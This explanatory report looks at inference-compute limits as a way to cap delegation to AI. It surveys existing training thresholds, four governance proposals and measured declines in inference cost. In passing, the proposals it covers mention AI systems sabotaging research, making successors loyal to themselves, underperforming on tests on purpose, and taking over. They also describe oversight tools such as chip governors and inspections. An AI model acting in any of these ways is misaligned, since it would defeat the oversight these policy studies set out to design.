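# Falling inference costs and compute-based limits on AI delegation

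## Using computation to limit how much is delegated to AI

Delegating to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions in place of a person. A software company delegates when AI agents write its code, and a bank delegates when a model rejects a loan application that a clerk would otherwise have read. Some researchers have proposed that governments or companies limit the amount of delegation through inference limits, which cap the computation used to run AI models. Computation is a practical thing to limit because computer operators already measure it routinely, while delegated authority has no unit of measurement. But the same work tends to need less computation, or less money, as the technology improves, so a limit that lawmakers set today may allow a very different amount of delegation in three years.

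### Inference and its units

During training, developers adjust a language model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference comes afterwards, when the trained model computes replies to users' prompts. A single reply takes far less computation than a training run, but the total grows with use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025), a law journal article, notes that for widely used systems, total inference computation can exceed training computation by several orders of magnitude (factors of hundreds or thousands).

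The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Model providers instead count tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of an English word long. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and the people who pay for computation measure it in dollars.

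An invented example shows how the units convert. Each parameter of a language model takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, not counting the extra computation for long inputs. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves a quarter of that in practice. In one hour it performs 9 × 10^17 FLOP, enough for 4.5 million tokens, or about 3.4 million words. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about 67 cents.

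Engineers and markets can change every figure in that calculation: the number of parameters used for each token, the chip's speed, the fraction of its peak speed it achieves, and the rental price. The unit in which a limit measures use therefore matters. A limit in FLOP and a limit in dollars may allow the same amount of work on the day they take effect but very different amounts a year later.

### Why regulators count computation

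Computation requires chips, buildings and electricity, all of which leave traces. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the builders of the largest models have needed growing quantities of scarce resources, so regulators could monitor the companies by tracking those resources. The alternative is to test what each model can do. This is closer to what regulators care about, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that evaluators have no standard method, outsiders find the results hard to verify, and developers cannot know the outcome before building the model.

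Their own case for counting computation rests on six properties. Computation correlates with a model's capability, is necessary for training, and is an objective number. Developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because large amounts are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. This case was made for training and applies only partly to inference.

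Running a model requires computation, and the operations can be counted just as they can in training. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and an auditor can convert those records into an estimate of operations. Reporting would also be simpler to administer because there are few large cloud companies. Inference is harder to estimate in advance, since a developer plans the size of a training run but not how many questions its customers will ask, though the number of chips it has gives an upper bound. Inference is also less concentrated than training. A training run usually occupies one supercomputer for a limited time, whereas each copy of the finished model can run on separate machines, and some models are small enough for a personal computer. Developers rarely publish how much computation they spend on inference, so a regulator would start with much less public data than exists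 for training.

### From computation to delegated authority

A regulator who caps inference is trying to limit the authority delegated to AI. The cap does this indirectly, using computation as a proxy for tokens, tokens as a proxy for completed work, and completed work as a proxy for that authority.

The first two links fit into a short formula. Let *L* be the limit in FLOP, *f* the number of FLOP per token, and *t* the number of tokens that a model uses to finish one task of a given kind. The permitted work *W*, meaning the number of such tasks that a company can hand over without exceeding the limit, is

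*W* = *L* / (*f* × *t*).

With the model from the earlier example, a task that takes 50,000 tokens needs 10^16 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP a year permits 100 million such tasks. The regulator controls only *L*, while *f* and *t* depend on how developers build their models and how customers use them. A smaller model lowers *f*, and reasoning at length before answering or starting again after a failure raises *t*.

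The third link is looser, and the formula has no term for it. Refusing a mortgage may take a few hundred tokens and summarizing a court file a hundred thousand, yet delegating the refusal hands over far more authority. An official who signs whatever a model drafts has also delegated the decision. A cap on computation can at best limit how much work AI systems do. It cannot separate important decisions from trivial ones, and a company under a tight cap might well leave the important ones to AI if they take few tokens.

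The next sections trace how the first two links change over time, because researchers can measure computation per token and tokens per task. The step from work to authority depends on law and management, and cannot be determined from figures on computing costs.

### What existing thresholds count

Lawmakers already use compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which a developer faces a legal duty or a ban. The best-known examples, from the European Union, the United States federal government and California, all count the computation used in training.

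The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, including amendments up to July 2026). The provider may contest the presumption. If it stands, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP of training, for counting a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that when regulators apply this test to a compressed or distilled model, they include the computation used to train the original. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied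 since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those providers since August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026).

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. According to Caputo, the order also covered data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10^20 operations per second. Of all these instruments, this provision came closest to covering inference, since a data centre can serve customers as well as train models. But the threshold was based on capacity rather than use, so it would have covered a large data centre whose chips sat idle but not a smaller one that ran inference constantly.

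California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward that total. It addresses how models are used more than the other two instruments do. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must assess the catastrophic risks of using its own frontier models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. It must also review its safeguards when it decides whether to use such a model "extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively" with a number, and it doesn't limit how many copies of a model a company may run once it has met these requirements.

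These totals do include some inference. The AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which involves running a model to write text for another model to learn from. Reinforcement learning also uses inference, because the model produces answers and is then adjusted according to their quality. In both cases the computation counts because it helps to make a model. The totals exclude the computation used to run the model for customers or staff.

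Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attached an obligation to inference computation. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found the same for the first two and regard it as a loophole, because developers can partly substitute inference for training. They estimate that a developer using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on inference can reach the same capability with about a hundredth of the training computation. They therefore want regulators to consider inference when applying training thresholds. That would give a better estimate of a model's capability but would not limit how much the model is used, so an inference limit would still be a new kind of rule.

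### Four forms of inference limit

The simplest limit is an absolute total of FLOP per year for a company, a sector or a country. The holder may use it on one enormous job or millions of small ones, in a single month or evenly over the year. Somebody has to record the computation done on every machine the holder uses, including rented ones.

A rate limit caps the FLOP/s in use at any one time, which in practice comes close to capping the number of chips at work. An inspector can check this by counting chips, without a ledger. A rate limit can still allow a lot of computation over time. The capacity figure in the American order, 10^20 FLOP/s, comes to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP over a year of continuous running, more than 300 times the training threshold in the AI Act. A rate limit restricts how many AI workers can operate at once, while a cap on total computation restricts how much work they can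 do in a year. Providers already impose commercial rate limits. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all cap how much each customer can send through their systems, and OpenAI's caps include one on tokens per minute. One can infer little about computation from these caps without knowing which model is running, since a large model uses more computation per token than a small one.

A share limit caps the fraction of its computation that a company may devote to some purpose, for example a tenth of its chip-hours for AI agents that do its research. If the company doubles its stock of chips, it may double the computation it gives to those agents, even before any gain in efficiency. A share limit also requires somebody to sort computation by purpose. This is hard to do from a chip's operations alone, because they may be the same whether the chip is answering a customer's question or generating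 training data.

A limit per request caps the FLOP or tokens that a model may use for a single reply. It restricts how long a model can reason about one problem but not how many requests a user can make, so a user can split a large job into pieces, or send the same prompt fifty times and keep the best answer. Usage is easy to measure, at least in tokens, because the large providers return a record with each reply that lists input tokens, output tokens and, where relevant, reasoning tokens. Ansari rates this kind of accounting as deployable now. However, his ratings assume a cooperative provider and users of low to medium skill, and he judges none of the twenty mechanisms he studied adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

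Whichever form a limit takes, if its number stays fixed, it permits more delegation as each task needs less computation. The earlier limit of 10^24 FLOP a year permits 100 million tasks at 10^16 FLOP each. If better methods halve the computation per task every year, the same limit permits 200 million tasks after one year, 400 million after two and 800 million after three. Article 51 of the AI Act addresses a related problem for training by directing the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". A limit in FLOP loosens only when tasks need fewer operations. A limit in dollars would loosen faster if chips also became cheaper, because each dollar would then buy more operations.

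## Proposals that would limit AI use by counting computation

Between March 2025 and August 2026, researchers published four proposals that describe, in varying detail, how governments could restrain AI by counting or inspecting computation. All four aim to stop or slow the development of AI systems that people could not control. None is meant to limit ordinary delegation, such as an accountant's use of AI agents to prepare tax returns, but some would affect it much more than others.

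One of the four proposals would cap the computing speed of every AI system, whatever its task, and so would limit delegation in general. Two would restrict how AI companies use AI in their own research, without restricting their customers. The fourth would restrict the training of new models but set no limit on running existing ones. No government has adopted any of them.

### A speed cap on every AI system

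The physicist Anthony Aguirre made the proposal closest to a general inference limit. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence because people could not control or predict it. He proposes hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which any system computes its outputs. The countries that host AI systems would enforce both caps and adjust these starting values "as appropriate".

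Aguirre sets a reporting threshold well below the caps. Companies would report the computation they use to train and run any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first they would send good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model, or about 100 of the newer B200 chips, which cost about $5 million at the time. The speed cap is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 H100s.

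The essay's *Appendixes* explain what to count. The accounting starts from the "compute causal graph" of an output, which contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes the computation used to produce the output, train the model and prepare its training data. If another AI model wrote some of that data, that model's computation counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, the accountant includes the earlier computation.

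From this graph Aguirre derives three quantities. Training Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of the model itself. Output Compute is all the computation behind one output, including the training of every model involved. The Inference Compute Rate is the speed at which Output Compute grows from one output to the next. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the Output Compute of two successive outputs, and *s* is the number of seconds between them, then

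rate = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / *s*.

A system that uses 10^17 FLOP per answer and gives one answer every ten seconds runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, however much computation its training took.

Under these definitions, a developer can't get around the training cap by training a small model on a large model's outputs. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took another 10^24, the small model's Training Compute is a little over 5 × 10^26, because the large model is part of its causal graph. The speed cap has no such correction, so the small model can do more work within it because it needs fewer operations per token.

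The definitions also treat long stretches of unsupervised AI work differently from work that people revise. When an agent keeps building on its own results, the computation behind them counts toward each new output. With a model trained on 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an agent running at the full 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the 10^27 FLOP cap after about 58 days. If a person significantly changed the material the agent was working from, the agent's earlier computation would no longer count, but the model's training would. Aguirre does not present this as a limit on delegation, but it would act as one for very large jobs. In his example of how the United States might introduce the caps, however, the 10^27 cap applies only to training, so an agent could keep building on its own results without ever reaching it.

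The speed cap would allow a very large amount of ordinary work. At the 10^16 FLOP per task assumed earlier, a system running at 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10,000 tasks a second, or about 300 billion a year. The cap also applies separately to each system of connected models and software, so a company could run several systems at once if their outputs did not depend on one another. The number of systems a large provider has is open to interpretation. Aguirre defines the rate by the computation that contributes to successive outputs, but suggests the speed of the whole cluster as an approximation. For a data centre that answers millions of unrelated customers, the approximation gives a far higher figure than the definition, so the choice between them could determine whether the provider exceeds the cap.

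Aguirre accepts that a cap on computation is blunt and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. For systems below the caps, he relies on licensing and on strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The strictest rules would apply to systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. A developer could escape strict liability by keeping its model's computation to a tenth of the caps or less.

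Aguirre would enforce the caps through ordinary law, backed by terms of use for the hardware and by controls built into the chips. An AI chip can hold a secret cryptographic key that ties the hardware to approved software. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, would license a set amount of training or inference, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens. When the licence ran out, the user would need new permission. If each licence covered only a small amount, the governor could switch a model off by not renewing the licence. Chips could also carry a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster and therefore its speed. In the appendixes' example, any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote governor, which would receive data on the cluster's use.

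Aguirre expects the original numbers to need revision. As chips get faster, he notes, the rules will cover smaller clusters and eventually single chips. He also expects that better algorithms may require a lower cap, or may make computation matter so little that regulators have to assess capabilities or risks directly. In a footnote he cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, he writes, "a computation limit would not be a useful one for very long". He proposes letting an international agency decide when and by how much to lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or to raise it if developers can guarantee safety.

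### Shares of a company's chips

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a form of share limit in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It published the proposal a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The group worries that AI systems will take over the research that produces better AI systems, and that progress will then become too fast for people to oversee. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

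Under the proposal, each leading AI company would have to use at least 70% of its computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for "capabilities" research, which means training stronger models, running experiments and running the AI systems that help with both. The authors offer these percentages as examples and call all their proposals tentative. A company with a million chips could use up to 50,000 for capabilities research. With the chip and the task from the earlier examples, 50,000 chips could complete about 39 billion tasks a year if the company used them only to run models.

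The proposal requires publication because a regulator probably could not tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used its published share to improve its products would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. The minimum share for published research would start at about 5%, low enough that misuse would do little harm, and rise towards 25% as the rules proved effective. The proposal allows for some leakage even then, and its modelling assumes that the published research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's computation would.

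The customer share also has a loophole. A company could sell inference to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data back. Under the proposal, companies would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that computation reported as customer use really was customer use.

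Since the 70% is a minimum, the proposal places no limit on what customers delegate. It would probably increase delegation outside the AI companies, because a company that now spends most of its computation on research would have to find buyers for far more inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later and more concrete proposal from the same group, gives an example in which the share of computation serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, regards this kind of shift as a benefit. In an August 2026 report, it proposed that when automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should encourage companies to move computation and staff to inference, new applications and safety work. Such a policy limits one use of AI by expanding the others, so it would not suit a government that wanted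 people to keep making decisions across the economy.

The AI Futures Project also offers an alternative that doesn't count computation. Companies could use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since its training ended. This limits how capable the AI researchers are and lets a company run as many copies as its chips allow. The AI Futures Project likes the rule because it would delay when an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The rule would also tend to give the public access to new models before the company's own researchers could use them. And it restrains companies most when progress is fast, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to object. A regulator would still have to know what the company's chips were doing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures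 as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any such restriction by using chips that nobody effectively monitors.

The AI Futures Project does not think constant shares are ideal. Most of the extra time they provide comes early, while AI systems are still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Shares are also crude. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the company ought to withdraw the model and investigate, but a limit on its research budget does not require that. The project would prefer independent assessors to estimate the danger each company poses and the government to set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. But it concedes that companies would pressure the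 assessors, and that a malicious government could abuse their judgements more easily than a percentage that applies to everyone.

The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. It might use a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If capabilities improved faster than intended, whether because of better algorithms or more chips, the government would have grounds to tighten the shares. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the authors think auditors could probably detect this.

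The November version by Larsen and Dean caps capabilities research directly. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. They measure computation in GPU-hours, which are the same as chip-hours. Each company would log the purpose, user and chip type of every computing job, and an independent auditor would check the totals. The proposal's website weights the hours by chip type, because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. Larsen and Dean acknowledge that companies determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but they argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures.

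### Limits on training, with existing models left free

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligent AI, propose a much stricter regime, though it would not limit the running of existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, which is further training of existing models, above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and the applicable ban would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

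These thresholds are low. The ban on new training starts at a tenth of the AI Act's threshold and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. That is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The proposal includes this buffer because its authors expected better algorithms to make models trained at any given scale more capable.

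To enforce the limits, governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and monitor them there. The threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the H100's speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they reach about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so MIRI's reporting threshold is around 60 times lower than Aguirre's. The authors chose it to fit the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP of training and two years to perform 10^24. The authors also wanted to spare hobbyists and doubted that governments could find much smaller clusters.

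Inspectors would check whether the chips in declared facilities were running old models or training new ones. The draft allows companies to run old models and does not limit how many copies they run or what work the copies do. There would be no monitoring outside the declared facilities. Under the earlier assumptions, 16 unmonitored chips could complete about 12.6 million tasks a year, more than a small firm could plausibly need.

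Scher and colleagues left inference unrestricted for practical reasons. An inspector can detect the creation of a new model much more easily than dangerous activity by an existing one, and they expected controls on inference to be more invasive. They also judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much through their own work. They write that if developers train models that can, governments will have to control inference as well. Models have since moved closer to that level. In August 2026 IFP found empirical support for the claim that AI companies were increasingly automating their research, although it considered the effect on the speed of progress poorly understood.

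Some provisions of the draft could still limit delegation indirectly. The treaty's governing council could cap the annual production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly for approved uses. Over time, the cap would restrict how much inference the world could run, even without a rule on inference. Inspectors could also slow chips down or restrict the connections between them where this helped distinguish permitted inference from banned training. If inspectors could not verify what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues rely on physical inspection because they trust chip-based controls less than Aguirre does. Aguirre believes current chips already have the hardware for a first version of remote licensing, while Scher and colleagues expect controls that could resist a government's covert tampering to take another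 two to five years to develop.

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the cluster size if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could block it. The paper suggests that the cluster size might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. It also proposes restricting research into more efficient algorithms and chips, so that the thresholds would not need constant revision.

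### Inspectors inside the companies

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, start with how to verify a slowdown and leave the numerical limits open. They propose that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. Under this "whole-lab inspection", the inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would make a slowdown enforceable without new monitoring technology. Each country would expose its companies' trade secrets to its main rival, but they reply that the companies are so poorly protected that determined governments can steal the secrets anyway.

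To prevent an intelligence explosion, the inspectors would monitor how much computation a company uses for internal inference, meaning the models it runs for its own staff and agents. They would also check whether the jobs that use the most computation advance AI capabilities. Choussat and Khoja do not say how much internal inference is too much. Like the AI Futures Project, they are concerned with AI research inside the companies and would not restrict customers.

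Two of their other suggestions address delegated authority more directly than counting FLOP does. Inspectors could limit how long AI agents may work on their own and stop them from taking high-stakes actions, such as starting a training run or approving a model's release. Cheaper computation does not weaken a rule that only people may start training runs, but it somewhat weakens a time limit, because a faster agent gets more done in the same eight hours. The time limit still guarantees that a person looks at the work at regular intervals.

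Choussat and Khoja say little about how governments would adjust such limits. They suggest that inspectors measure how much post-training improves a model's capability and efficiency, and use the results to decide whether to block its deployment. Inspectors would then review efficiency gains before they reached the company's agents. The inspectors would have wide discretion, and two rival governments would have to agree on how to use it.

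### Prospects for adoption

All four remain proposals. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Choussat and Khoja think the will for a slowdown could appear quickly, for example if advanced AI caused waves of unemployment or put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach.

The president is the main obstacle in the United States. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026), describes Donald Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding regulation of AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), found it still unclear what form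 any action on AI would take.

Supporters have not settled on a rule either. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if no one works out a better one first. IFP also calls the term vague. Its recommendations are preparatory steps, including more disclosure by the companies about automated research and building a data centre whose use of computation outsiders could fully verify.

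## How the cost of a given capability is measured

A fixed limit allows more delegated work as the cost of that work falls. Published estimates of the decline in cost range from 7% a year to 900 times a year, where "10 times a year" means the same thing costs a tenth as much twelve months later. The studies differ in what they hold constant, which models they follow and which months they cover.

### Four measures

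The simplest measure tracks one model's posted price per million tokens from month to month. Quality stays constant because the model stays the same. Economists call this a matched-model index. It misses much of what buyers gain, because AI improves mainly through new models. Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens all year, and in June a competitor releases model B, which does equally well for $2. Buyers can then get the same quality for a fifth of the price, but the index doesn't fall because A's price hasn't changed.

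The cost of a capability can be measured as the lowest token price at a fixed score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions. The researcher picks a score to stand in for quality, such as 50% on a science exam, and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. This measure captures switches to cheaper models, but it leaves out the number of tokens used. If a new model charges a fifth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens to answer the same questions, the buyer saves nothing.

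Researchers calculate the cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines this kind of measure as the least money a model needs to reach the target score. A model that cannot reach the score however much is spent has no finite cost, so researchers can track the cost of an ability only from the date a model first has it.

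The price per completed task is the cost of one finished piece of work, such as a repaired software bug, including any failed attempts. Quality stays constant if the researcher fixes both the task and the standard for completing it. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and somebody can recognize failures and try again, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per success, while one that costs 15 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 17 cents per success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework that combines accuracy and cost.

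A simpler version is the average cost per task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and records their prices, reported in July 2026 that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, cost $0.55 and $0.21 per task on its tests. The work a limit permits is also counted in tasks, so the price per completed task matters most for a limit in dollars, but it is the measure with the least data.

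### The lowest token price at a given score

An early estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) takes the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and traces the lowest token price at which any model matched each score. The study covers April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score.

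The best-known estimate is that the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell by a factor of 40 per year. GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% for $0.12. Epoch got the factor of 40 by fitting a trend through six successively cheaper models. The first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27, so the choice of method noticeably affects the result. The 33% threshold is also low, since guessing would score 25%.

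The fastest decline in the published data is in the price of matching the score of a later model, GPT-4o, on the same exam. The estimate is based on four models released between May and December 2024, during which time the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Extending this fall of about 60 times in seven months to a full year gives a much larger figure. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not persist. The slowest declines, at about 9 times a year, are in the price of matching the scores of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

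### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Token counts became more important with the spread of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (first published November 2025, revised March 2026), accounts for the number of tokens each model used, which it takes from Epoch's benchmark records. Its prices come from old copies of Artificial Analysis's website, which showed the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025.

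They studied three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the American mathematics competition AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. The GPQA data cover 93 models, the software data only 19. For each benchmark they estimated the equation

log(cost) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time.

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast cost changes each year among models with the same score. The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a cost-conscious buyer would choose among those.

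On this basis, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on the mathematics test and 4.7 on the software test. The paper's summary figure is a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The 90% confidence interval is 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and 0.7 to 32 for the software test, which includes the possibility of no decline. With every model included, the factors were lower, at 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 respectively.

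Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than most of Epoch's because they counted tokens, started a year later and so missed the early period of the market, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They cite similarly moderate rates from *Cost-of-Pass*, where the cost fell by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year on two sets of mathematics problems. Like Epoch, they found that the rate depends heavily on how capable the models are. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA scores but only 1.7 in the lowest.

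Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress over time was associated with higher spending per run. The estimates for record-holders rest on only five to seven models per benchmark, so the exact rates are very uncertain. Still, they imply that a fixed compute limit can become less restrictive for work that models already do well, while the newest abilities use up more of it.

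In *The plunging price of thought*, a later Epoch report, Luke Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. They used five benchmarks covering science, mathematics, chess and other game puzzles, and looked for the cheapest way to reach each score, including how long to let a model reason. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe this as a trend of the past five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the figures before 2023 are extrapolations.

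The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for guessing, which corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. An o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 reached this score at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 per question, a reduction by a factor of about 725. The cost therefore fell roughly a hundredfold per year, which is far from typical.

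According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the report, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 66% on average in the first quarter after a model first reaches it, a rate of about 75 times a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or about 5 times a year. The slowdown appears on three of the five benchmarks. Costs also fell faster in mathematics (16 to 19 times a year) than in games (7 to 9 times). Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up, but they did not test this.

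If the pattern holds, a dollar limit designed around this year's hardest tasks would loosen very quickly for those tasks and more slowly for routine work. The average 13-fold annual fall in cost applies only to buyers who switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, which most don't do. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, in which case the cost of reaching a given score falls faster than the cost of useful work. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge both problems and warn against treating their figures as exact.

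### A price index for the whole market

The best deals are only part of the market. To measure how prices changed across the full range of models on sale, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. His main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

To hold quality constant, Zhu needed a measure of capability that covered models tested on different benchmarks. He combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is at the same time. This gave one capability number, *θ*, for each of 782 models. He then estimated

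log(price) = *α* + *β* × *θ* + *δ*ₜ,

where *β* shows how much more a buyer pays per token for a more capable model, and *δ*ₜ is a separate effect for each month *t*. Changes in *δ*ₜ from month to month show how the price moves at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic index and have long used it for computers, which also improve mainly through new models. Zhu re-estimated the equation over successive periods of 13 months, because the premium for capability shrank over time.

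At constant capability, the token price fell by about 40% a year (a log change of −0.51), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu found a fall of only 7% a year when he tracked the prices of the same models from month to month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this matched-model method to price software in its consumer price index. An agency that adjusted a dollar limit with such an index would therefore miss most of the decline.

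The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for about the same price. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The estimated price decline depends on how one treats errors in the capability scale. Zhu's main method tends to understate how much buyers pay for capability, so it gives a cautious estimate of the decline. Two other methods give annual declines in log price of 0.75 and 0.89. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of the models barely changed but the distances between them did, and the three methods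 gave rates between 0.34 and 0.38. Across all six combinations of method and benchmark set, the price fell by between 29% and 59% a year, though in two of them the 95% interval includes zero decline.

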